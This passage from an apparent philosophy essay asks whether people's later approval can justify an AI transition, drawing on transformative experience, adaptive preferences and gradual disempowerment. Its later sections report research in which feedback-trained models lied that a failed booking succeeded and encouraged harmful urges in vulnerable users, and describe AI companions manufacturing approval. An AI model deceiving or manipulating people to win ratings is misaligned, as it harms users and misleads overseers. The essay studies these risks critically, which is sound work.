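Here P is the present self's estimate of how likely each possible future s is if the person does *a*. Uₛᵢ(a) is the value of that future to the self at time i, and αₛᵢ is that self's weight. The example above is the simplest case, with two selves and no uncertainty.

Pettigrew suggests that the weights should depend on how closely the selves are connected. A self may count for more if the present self has benefited from its sacrifices, or if the two share memories, beliefs or values. In the example, a mild change might leave the later self with a weight of 0.6, which makes the change worth 6.8, more than staying. A drastic change might reduce that weight to 0.4, making the change worth only 5.2, although the later self likes it just as much. Weighting selves this way gives people some protection against a future whose inhabitants are delighted with it but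 have almost nothing in common with them.

The same protection would be dangerous if a society used it to make moral decisions. Slave owners in 1800 shared few values with descendants who would be glad of abolition, so it would have let them give those descendants' views very little weight. Pettigrew's theory concerns what a person should choose for her own life, and it gives no reason to think that values more distant from her current ones are worse.

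The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises two other objections from Paul. The first is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves too much like other people. This matters less for a transition lasting decades, because many of the later judges will be other people. The second is that his method assumes selves with different values can be compared on a single scale. This is a bigger problem here, because the figure of 10 means little if people after the transition just describe an ordinary good life more enthusiastically than people do now.

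Pettigrew also accepts that following his rule can lead to different choices depending on how finely someone describes the options. His solution is to describe them in enough detail to include everything any of the person's selves will ever care about. A prospective parent might be able to do this roughly, but nobody could do it for the AI transition, because people don't yet know what they will care about afterwards.

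### Judging only the life one leads

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) thinks it is a mistake to look for one self whose preferences can rank every possible life. He imagines a philosopher who must choose between a job at Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. If the better life is the one he actually comes to prefer, he has to know what he will do before he can work out what he should do. The endorsement test has the same problem when it is used to choose between a fast and a slow transition, if people would endorse whichever one they went through.

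Averaging the opinions of all the selves a person might become doesn't work either. Suppose someone could lead either of two lives. She would rate both at −20 if she led the first, and both at 20 if she led the second. Each life then averages zero, although she would hate leading the first and love leading the second. Pettigrew's formula avoids this mistake because it counts only the selves who exist in the future it is evaluating.

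The table adapts one of Bykvist's cases to the AI transition. Positive numbers mean that the person likes a life, negative numbers that she dislikes it, and zero that she is indifferent. Bykvist proposes that each possible self should judge only the life it leads. By that standard the second life is better, because she would rate it 20 while living it and the first −20 while living that one. This proposal can conflict with what people prefer when they look back.

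| | Her rating of life without the transition | Her rating of life after it |
|---|---|---|
| If the transition doesn't happen | 0 | −2 |
| If it happens | 8 | 6 |

Someone might prefer life without the transition whether or not it happens, yet like her life if it does and be indifferent to her life if it doesn't. Bykvist therefore thinks the transition would give her the better life. She might have these attitudes if the transition made her more cheerful about everything, including the past she misses.

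Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion with an example about dessert. On one menu, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the other, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. The first menu is clearly better, even though you would wish you had the ice cream, because the second gives you the dessert you prefer but makes you hate it.

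If people judged the transition only by their own preferences, the endorsement test would favor the second menu. It would fail a transition that gave everyone a wonderful life and standards high enough to see how it could have been better, but pass one that left everyone miserable and convinced that the alternative was worse. Asking people how good their lives are, as well as whether they endorse the transition, would distinguish the two cases.

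Bykvist acknowledges that his solution is incomplete. He assumes that each person's attitudes stay the same throughout her life, and that they are rational and her own. The AI transition would change people's attitudes partway through their lives, so we would still need something like Pettigrew's weights.

### "As judged by themselves"

Governments already face a small version of this problem when they try to influence people's choices without forcing them, for example by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. In 2008 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called such measures nudges and proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to stop officials from imposing their own values.

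Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a problem raised by Paul and Sunstein: if a nudge leads someone to make a choice that changes her values, she may approve of it afterwards only because her values changed. Suppose a government steers hesitant couples into having children. Most of them might be glad, but couples left alone might be equally glad to have remained childless. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard named in their title gives no unique answer in such cases. They think comparing people's welfare might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Pettigrew would replace the standard with one based on his weighted average.

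Unanimous retrospective endorsement applies almost the same standard to a far larger intervention, but it loses most of the protection Thaler and Sunstein wanted. Officials who have to satisfy citizens' existing values can't simply impose their own, but an AI company could impose its values and still meet the retrospective standard if people later came to share them.

### Choosing who to become

Paul concludes that people facing transformative choices should decide whether they want to discover who they will become. On this view, a curious person could accept the vampires' offer without pretending to know what it would be like. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to make such discoveries for themselves. According to the University of Cambridge, someone who tells a friend not to take a job or move abroad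 may be violating this right. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of Akhlaghi's account, including his claim that interference is permissible only when something outweighs the right.

Silver (2026) argues in *Don't Tell Me to Change* that people who have a choice also have a right not to undergo transformative experiences, because they are entitled to affirm the lives they have already made. Two people can usually exercise their rights without conflict, since one can become a parent while her neighbour stays childless. But if she wants to discover what their country would become under AI government and he wants it to stay as it is, they can't both get what they want.

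Akhlaghi thinks it is very important that people can regard who they have become as the result of their own decisions. Most people could not honestly regard themselves this way if a few companies had brought about the transition. Someone might therefore like her new values and still refuse to endorse how she acquired them.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a way of changing one's values that is less open to this complaint. She argues that people often work towards values they can't yet fully appreciate. A student might take a music class because she senses that symphonies are worthwhile, even though they bore her. At first she may have to bribe herself with chocolate to stay awake, but she hopes eventually to listen for the music's own sake. She is trying to change her own tastes, rather than satisfying her present ones or waiting for someone else to give her new ones. If she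 comes to love symphonies, her approval carries more weight than that of someone who woke up one morning with different tastes, because she tested the new value as she acquired it.

People could approach some of the changes AI brings in the same spirit. A town might shorten its working week by a day and give residents several years to find out whether they could value a life with less work, before deciding whether to go further. Some residents would probably discover that they couldn't, as some music students do. Unlike a music student, who can drop the class, they could return to the longer week only if employers still needed them.

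## When is approval only adjustment to fewer options?

Once employers no longer need workers, people who miss their jobs can't get them back, and some may decide that work was never worth doing. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it has shifted to fit the options a person has, often without her noticing. Von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive" in a different sense.

In the standard example, from Aesop, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a reissue of his 1983 book, uses the fable to criticize judging an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Similarly, if people stop wanting a say in how AI systems govern them because they know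 they won't get one, their approval can't show that it was right to take that say away.

Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately reshape their wants, which he calls character planning. A violinist who loses two fingers might train as a conductor, knowing why she is doing it. She and the fox both end up wanting what they can have, but he gets there by thinking less of the grapes he can't reach, while people like her usually learn to value their remaining options more.

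*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that the fox has gone wrong because the real cause of his preference has to stay hidden from him. If he admitted that he had gone off the grapes because they were out of reach, he could no longer explain his dislike by their taste. The violinist can admit that she took up conducting because she could no longer play, and still love it just as much. Colburn doesn't fault the fox merely for changing unconsciously, since hardly anyone deliberately cultivates a desire for food or sleep.

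An interviewer could test this. Suppose a woman in 2060 doesn't mind that AI systems write the laws, and the interviewer suggests that she lost interest in politics because her vote stopped mattering. If she agrees and says she decided to spend her time on things she could change, she resembles the violinist. If she insists that politics was always pointless, she may be more like the fox, although she may also be right about politics.

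Even if someone deliberately chose to be content, her contentment would be weak evidence about whether the transition was right. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who was born into slavery, taught people to want only what was in their own control. A slave who followed this teaching might become sincerely serene, but his serenity wouldn't count in favour of slavery.

### The widows of Singur

Amartya Sen found an example of such adjustment in a 1944 health survey of the area around Singur, near Calcutta (Lal and Seal 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). A famine had killed some two to three million people in Bengal the year before. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, none of whom called her health indifferent. Widows were among the most neglected people in rural Bengal,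 so Sen did not believe that they were healthier. He thought they had learned to expect so little that they no longer saw anything wrong.

One survey can't establish that. The widows may have been younger than the widowers, or less willing to complain to strangers. Later Indian figures also look different. Agrawal and Keshri (2014) found in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* that illness was 13 per cent more common among older widows than among older widowers in 2004.

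Better evidence comes from comparing what people say about their health with something more objective. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, did this with a 1995–96 survey of nearly 34,000 people aged 60 and over. They checked whether people with similar disabilities, chronic illnesses and hospital stays rated their health in the same way. They found little evidence that men and women within a region used different standards, but the region a woman lived in generally did affect how she rated her health. Sen had noticed that people from Kerala reported worse health than people from Bihar, although they lived much longer. So expectations do seem to affect what people report, but they needn't produce the difference between women and men that the Singur figures suggest.

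*Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) argues more generally that people with little hope of improvement often take pleasure in small mercies and cut their desires down to what seems feasible. Sen thinks this makes sense, because it saves them from constant frustration. But someone who is underfed and overworked is deprived whatever she says about it, and her acceptance helps the arrangement last. He warns against treating a lack of protest as evidence that there is no inequality.

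In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003) argues that satisfaction is a poor measure of justice. Unjust conditions have often shaped how satisfied people say they are, so relying on their answers favours the status quo. She would look instead at what people are able to do and be. She lists ten capabilities, including taking part in politics, that any just society, rich or poor, must guarantee to everyone up to some threshold. Nobody has to use a capability, so a citizen who never votes has lost nothing as long as she could have voted.

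Satisfaction can fall while people's prospects improve. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. A satisfaction survey would have made the programme look like a failure. The endorsement test has the same weakness, because a government that kept people ignorant of what they had lost could win more approval than one that told them.

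### In defence of contented people

Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few critics give adaptive preferences no weight at all. Doing so would be strange, since nearly everyone's ambitions have shrunk to fit what is possible. A forty-year-old who once wanted to be an astronaut and now wants to be a good geography teacher has adapted, and nobody would think she should still want to be an astronaut.

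The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He would separate the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If the teacher reflects on her ambition and stands by it, an outsider has no obvious right to overrule her.

However, the appraisal may have adapted too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who hates washing the dishes and disapproves of herself for hating it. If she reflects, she will side with obedience. Friedman plausibly thinks the woman's resentment may be a better guide to what she wants for herself. People who had grown up under AI government might likewise feel a moment's annoyance at having no say and put it down to immaturity.

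Serene Khader, in her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, objects to the picture of deprived people as dupes. A woman who lets her husband eat first may want the food as much as he does, but depend on his goodwill for her safety or her children's schooling. She has made the best bargain open to her, and with more options she would make a better one without changing her values. Khader still worries about some adaptive preferences, roughly those that harm a person's basic flourishing and that the person would probably give up in better conditions. But she treats such preferences as a reason to talk to the person, who knows things about her situation that an outsider doesn't. In an AI transition, a clerk who praises the AI system that manages him may just be protecting his job.

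Elizabeth Barnes argues that calling a preference adaptive cannot by itself show that the circumstances are bad, though she doesn't deny that people adapt to bad circumstances. Many disabled people say they are happy as they are and wouldn't want a cure, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. Barnes replies that they would say so only if they already believed that disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. A gay man in a hostile country may also be glad to be gay although his life would be easier if he were straight, and few philosophers would now dismiss his gladness as adaptation.

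A critic in 2060 might think a life without paid work is empty. If everyone around him is content without it, he can't conclude that they have merely adjusted to having fewer options just because he values work. He needs other evidence that they have lost something, such as worse health or a rush to take jobs whenever any appear.

### How completely people adapt

A 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims by Philip Brickman and colleagues gives weaker support than popular accounts often suggest for the claim that people get used to almost anything. The 29 people paralysed in accidents were happier than most people would guess, but clearly less happy than the control group. They rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.82 for the controls.

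Later researchers followed the same people for years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated in 2008 that Britons who became disabled recovered about 30 to 50 per cent of the well-being they had lost, and recovered less if the disability was severe. Richard Lucas, using German and British data, found lasting falls in life satisfaction after disability, with little adaptation. These findings are averages, so they don't contradict the disabled people Barnes has in mind. The studies also can't separate the effects of an impairment from the effects of inaccessible buildings and other people's prejudice.

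Unemployment also has a lasting effect on life satisfaction. Lucas and three colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for fifteen years and found that people became much less satisfied after losing their jobs. They partly recovered, but on average did not return to their old level even after finding work again.

Researchers' answers can also depend on what they measure. Andreas Knabe and colleagues found in 2010 that unemployed Germans were less satisfied with their lives than employed ones but felt about as good over the course of a day, because they spent more of it on things they enjoyed. George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel describe colostomy patients, who wear a bag to collect waste. These patients reported being fairly happy, but their preferences hadn't adapted along with their moods, and they would have given up some of their remaining years to be rid of the bag. This is mildly encouraging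 for the endorsement test, since people who feel fine may still be able to say that something went wrong.

Adaptation could go much further after an AI transition. In Britain, Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt men less where many other people were unemployed, and long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they officially retired, although little else in their lives changed. Much of the pain of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect. If hardly anyone had a job, that pain might disappear. This would be a real improvement rather than sour grapes, but it would also remove one sign that people had lost something else with their jobs, such as bargaining power.

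### Losing influence in acceptable steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines that loss of power. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work, collect the revenue and staff the police, those institutions will have much less reason to do what people want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

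This can happen through competition, without any AI system seizing power. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human officials falls behind its rivals. Each loss of human influence also makes the next harder to resist, because companies that grow rich on AI can spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might stay rich through state payments or shares in AI companies. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. Nussbaum describes countries where women have a right to vote on paper but can't safely use it. People in this scenario would be in a similar position, except that they could vote freely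 but with little effect.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide the shift in economic power, and that this shift could bring harms people can't easily recognise in advance. They don't predict that people would end up content, but if people also adapt their preferences to the options they have left, it is easy to imagine everyone endorsing the result. A woman might accept an AI tax adviser in 2028, an AI judge for small claims in 2035 and an AI-drafted budget in 2042, each because it worked better than what came before. By 2060 she might find the idea of ordinary people arguing over a budget slightly absurd.

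Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment would not detect this. They use the word for how far a system satisfies what people want, so a state that ignored its citizens would become better aligned as they stopped wanting anything from it. Their definition of disempowerment is more useful here, because whether people can command resources or influence outcomes doesn't depend on what they want. They propose tracking, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation, which researchers could measure however happy people were.

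*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people lose influence as AI advances, because they assume that AI progress continues without interruption. Public resistance could interrupt it, but people who have adapted to each step are unlikely to resist the next. Adaptation therefore makes the assumption more plausible.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losing the ability to direct society's resources would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell. Someone could object that most people already leave the water supply to engineers, and that one vote among fifty million has almost no effect. The woman in 2060 may also disagree with them, and Barnes's argument is a reason not to put that down to adaptation. A more practical worry is that her approval in 2060 is a judgment only on how the systems have treated her so far. If they begin to treat her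 badly in 2070, she will no longer have the influence to change them.

### Four ways to check

Suppose Marta, a former town councillor, says in 2060 that it was right to hand the council's work to AI systems. We could find out in several ways whether she approves only because she has adjusted to having fewer options.

One test is whether she knows what she gave up. Marta does, because she spent ten years on the council, but her grandson has only read about it. This test guards against the kind of ignorance Nussbaum found in Andhra Pradesh, but not against sour grapes, since the fox could see the grapes. Requiring first-hand knowledge would also eventually leave nobody qualified to judge. By that standard, neither people born deaf nor people who have always been able to hear could judge deafness.

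Restoring the lost option would be a more revealing check. A preference should last if it rests on experience, but change if it depended on the option being unavailable. The town could elect a council with real powers for five years and then vote on whether to keep it. If Marta still preferred the AI systems, her approval would deserve far more trust than an answer in a survey.

But habits can outlast the limits that produced them. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that years after reunification, East Germans still wanted much more from the state than West Germans did, and estimated that the gap would take one or two generations to close. Observers of a five-year trial could mistake a habit of that kind for sound approval. The new council might also fail because nobody remembered how to run one, which would be a good reason to reject it in 2060 but no evidence that abolishing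 the old one had been right. After a thorough enough transition, there might be no way to restore human control even for a trial. It would be safer to leave some towns with human councils from the start.

Marta could also be asked whether she would choose the same for her children. People who have given up hope for themselves often still have it for their daughters. A mother who can't read may insist that her girls go to school. If Marta wants her daughter to have the influence she says she doesn't miss, that suggests she has only adjusted to having less. Yet parents' hopes adapt as well. The old clown whose father broke his legs might have done the same to a son of his own. Parents can also want something different for a child because other people are cruel. A gay father who sees nothing wrong with being gay may still hope his son is straight because he fears how the neighbours would treat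 a gay son.

Finally, researchers could ask newcomers, such as people who move to Marta's town from a country that kept human government. They haven't had decades to get used to having no say. If they come to approve within a year or two, that suggests the arrangement has merits. However, people who dislike AI government won't move there, and those who do may be escaping something worse. Newcomers' disapproval would be ambiguous too, since they might only need time to appreciate what the residents already understand.

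Using several checks together helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose 1,000 people approve of the transition, 600 for sound reasons and 400 because they have adjusted to fewer options. Suppose also that each check passes 90 per cent of the first group and half of the second.

| | Sound approval | Adjustment | Share of passes that are adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 600 | 400 | 40% |
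| After one check | 540 | 200 | 27% |
| After two independent checks | 486 | 100 | 17% |

If the same habit of mind let people pass both checks, the second would remove hardly any of the remaining 200. Two independent checks would remove more of them, but would also reject the approval of 114 people who had good reasons for it. Someone would have to tell those people that their approval didn't count, which Khader and Barnes object to. A failed check is therefore better used as a reason to ask Marta what she meant.

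## Could AI systems produce the approval they are judged by?

Marta may have come to approve of AI government without anybody trying to change her mind. But the AI systems that run her town talk to her every day, and if their developers need her approval, they have a motive to train the systems to win it.

Suppose a developer can introduce advanced AI under policy A or policy B. If nobody tried to influence people's opinions, 92 per cent would later endorse A and 60 per cent would endorse B. But B includes AI companions that gradually make their users fonder of AI, so 99 per cent endorse it by the time of the survey. A developer who goes by measured endorsement will choose B, even though far more people would have endorsed A without the companions' influence.

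The companions have won over 39 of every 40 people who would otherwise have dissented. If the developer added the same companions to policy A, measured endorsement would be 99.8 per cent. A would be ahead again, but by 0.8 points instead of the 32 it would lead by if neither policy had companions. The developer would then gain very little endorsement by improving people's lives, because the companions could persuade almost anyone who was unhappy.

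Requiring unanimity strengthens the motive to produce approval, because even an excellent policy would leave some dissenters. The developer couldn't outvote them by creating new minds that approve, so it would have to change the dissenters' views.

Extremely high approval can therefore be a reason for suspicion. In October 2002 Iraqi officials announced that all 11.4 million eligible voters had backed Saddam Hussein, and few people abroad took this as a sign of his popularity. A secret ballot can protect voters who are afraid to say no, but it does not help against policy B, because the people the companions have won over are sincere in their approval.

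### When a system can change what people want

Training a system to raise approval can be enough to cause this, even if the developer doesn't intend it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the problem. Most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, but in this model the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each action the system takes can change θ as well as the world. R(s, a, s′; θ) is how someone in state θ would rate the action a that turned situation s into situation s′.

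The designer has to decide which θ supplies the ratings. One option is to rate each step by the person's state at the time, and another is to rate every step by the person's final state, θ_T:

Real-time reward = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Final reward = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_T)

Final reward is the closest counterpart to retrospective endorsement. Its attraction is that people usually understand things better afterwards.

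Bob, the main example, has no interest in conspiracy theories. A system can show him some, which turns him into a believer. He rates the first showing at −100, but as a believer he rates each later one at 100. After n steps, his real-time total is −100 + 100(n − 1), or 100(n − 2), so converting him scores better than leaving him alone if there are more than two steps. Under final reward, the believer rates every step, including the first, and the total is 100n. Converting him then scores better from the first step, and his original objection is ignored. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche for influence incentives".

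They point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose Bob is recovering from a stroke and hates the idea of physiotherapy, but will be glad of every session once he has started. Most people would want the system to persuade him. The two cases are mathematically identical, so somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Under four of these objectives, an AI system would treat Bob as follows.

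| Whose ratings count | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if there are more than two steps | His later enthusiasm outweighs his early objection |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him immediately | His early objection counts for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a believer, it would keep him one |
| Those of every Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | It often permits nothing except inaction |

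Using a person's original preferences can also make him miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Surveying people throughout the transition, instead of only at the end, wouldn't remove the incentive either. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the person's average rating would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system maximising real-time reward will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Persuading the person lowers the reward only temporarily, while the higher ratings continue. A transition lasting decades would give a system plenty of time to make up the lost reward.

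### Why a limit on regret is not enough

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting regret instead of maximising approval, which removes the reward for pushing approval ever higher. But a system can still meet the limit in the wrong way. Suppose a woman's regret, judged from her final preferences, would be 30 and the tolerance is 10. The system could give her a better life or change her preferences until she minded less, and either would satisfy the limit equally well.

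They therefore add a limit on influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀, such as leaving her alone. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where d is some measure of distance. The gap must never exceed a maximum δ, and the sum of all the gaps must stay within a budget B. The budget makes lasting changes expensive, because a shift of 2 that persists for fifty steps uses up 100.

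Because the formula compares averages, it could miss some kinds of influence. Suppose support for AI is scored from −10 to 10, and a system is equally likely to move a neutral citizen to either extreme. Her expected score is still 0, so Δ is zero even though the system is certain to change her view. Comparing the full distribution of possible outcomes would detect this influence.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem for a whole society. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system the right comparison may be a human tutor, who also changes what pupils care about. But nobody knows what eight billion people would have come to value without advanced AI.

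Another of their constraints forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories were false. It might not protect someone whose news feed showed real mistakes by human judges slightly more prominently than real mistakes by AI judges. She could have accurate beliefs about both and still come to care more about the mistakes she kept seeing. Other constraints require the system to avoid setting a person's passing wants against her deeper values, and to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Keeping her options open matters most if the other constraints fail, because she can then still change course.

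The limit on regret also depends on when the final judgment is made, because the effects of AI persuasion can fade. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots built on 19 language models. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, roughly two fifths of the change in opinion remained. If the effect of the companions in policy B faded at the same rate once people stopped using them, endorsement would fall from 99 per cent to about 76 per cent within a month.

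However, people would probably keep using these systems, and companions that talk to someone every day can renew their influence before it fades. A later date could then make the problem worse by allowing more time for persuasion. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of on one date. Surveying people on dates the developer didn't know in advance would also help, because the developer couldn't time the persuasion to peak just before the survey.

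### What training on approval does

Experiments have produced some of the behaviour that the theory predicts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by another language model. In one set of conversations, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling.

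In other conversations, users told the model about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and some rated it highly for encouraging those urges. The researchers described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew about them and encourage their urges, while treating almost everyone else properly. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety training did little to prevent the behaviour, and using another AI model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

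Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, the experiment can't show how many real people are susceptible. It does show that a model can learn to target a small vulnerable minority during training without being told to look for one. Two per cent of the world's population is 160 million people. This targeting is especially worrying under a unanimity test, because a system trying to win over the last few dissenters would do better if it learned what works on each of them.

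Waiting before asking for a rating would expose the lie about the imaginary ticket, because the user will find out at the airport. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) proposed something similar for recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. They suggested showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking how well it matched their goals. They noted that many people watch more television than they later endorse.

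*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hindsight can improve training by comparing two ways of training a shopping chatbot. In the usual way, the customer rates the chatbot straight after the conversation. In the other, the customer first learns a simulated outcome, such as whether the television he chose has the resolution he wanted. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told him, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Another language model played the customers during training.

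They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant was given a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret. They scored actual benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid.

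| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although customers of the first would on average have been better off buying nothing. Their later ratings clearly differed. This is good evidence for retrospective judgment when the problem is that people hold a false belief and later events will correct it.

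But the researchers told participants what to want. The chatbot could mislead them about a television's resolution, but it had no chance to persuade them that resolution didn't matter. A chatbot that could change what people wanted might have earned high ratings both before and after the outcome was known. The experiment also tested hindsight only minutes after the decision. And participants learned the truth from the researchers, whereas people judging the AI transition might have to rely on the AI systems to tell them how it had gone.

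### When the people most affected don't complain

Real conversations suggest that regret is a poor sign of false beliefs when nothing corrects them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classification covered conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But at that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of them.

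The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations like these, in which users had acted against their values, received far fewer positive ratings than average. Other users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most of these users still believed the theories, and conversations of this kind received more positive ratings than average.

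The low ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The high ratings from people with distorted beliefs are harder to explain away. Those people had been seriously harmed, but a satisfaction survey would have counted them as successes.

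In both studies, people objected once they could see that something had gone wrong. The shoppers learned that the television was unsuitable, and the people who sent Claude's messages saw how the recipients responded. The conspiracy believers never saw that anything was wrong, and they treated each new confirmation as further proof. If an AI transition left people with false beliefs about how it had gone, many might sincerely endorse it for the rest of their lives.

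### Can approval count if somebody caused it?

Rejecting every opinion that an AI system had influenced would be too strict. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans each talk to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's story, and few people would dismiss the participants' new doubts because a chatbot caused them.

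Howard defends a similar view in her discussion of Rawls's forced conversion. In her version, a psychiatrist considers using shock therapy to make a patient give up a philosophical belief, knowing that she will later endorse both her new belief and the treatment. He can defend treating her by saying that she will be glad, but the only reason he can give for her being glad is that he will have treated her, which explains her approval without justifying it or the treatment.

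But Howard thinks Rawls dismisses the patient's approval too quickly. Everyone's values have causes, including upbringing, friendships and physical abilities. The patient's approval is worthless if the treatment implanted it. But if she developed new values over the years and can defend them with her own reasons, it matters much less that the treatment set them off. Education also shapes values this way, and children rarely choose their schooling.

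This seems right about education, but a test of whether people can give reasons is easy to pass when a machine can supply the reasons. Bob the believer could talk for hours about why the official story is false. In Hackenburg's trials, the chatbots persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. An AI system could give every citizen a thoughtful defence of the transition, tailored to their interests, whether or not the transition deserved one.

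Bernard Williams proposed a stricter principle for judging political power. He argued that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. If a king's priests teach peasants that God chose the king, the peasants' belief is not evidence that he has a right to rule, though he may still have one.

Williams was thinking of coercive power, and an AI company can't imprison anyone. But a company whose systems supply most people's news, advice and companionship might shape opinion more thoroughly than a medieval church could, so it seems reasonable to extend the principle to such a company. Under policy B, the principle would disqualify the approval of the 39 per cent whom the companions won over, but not that of the other 60 per cent.

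Williams acknowledged that it is hard to say when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense, and schooling illustrates the difficulty. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new textbooks in different provinces at different times, partly to shape pupils' political views. Davide Cantoni and colleagues later surveyed students at Peking University and found that those who had used the new books thought better of China's system of government. The state had produced some of its own approval through ordinary lessons. But democracies also teach children to value their constitutions, so a principle that disqualified all such approval would leave few governments with any.

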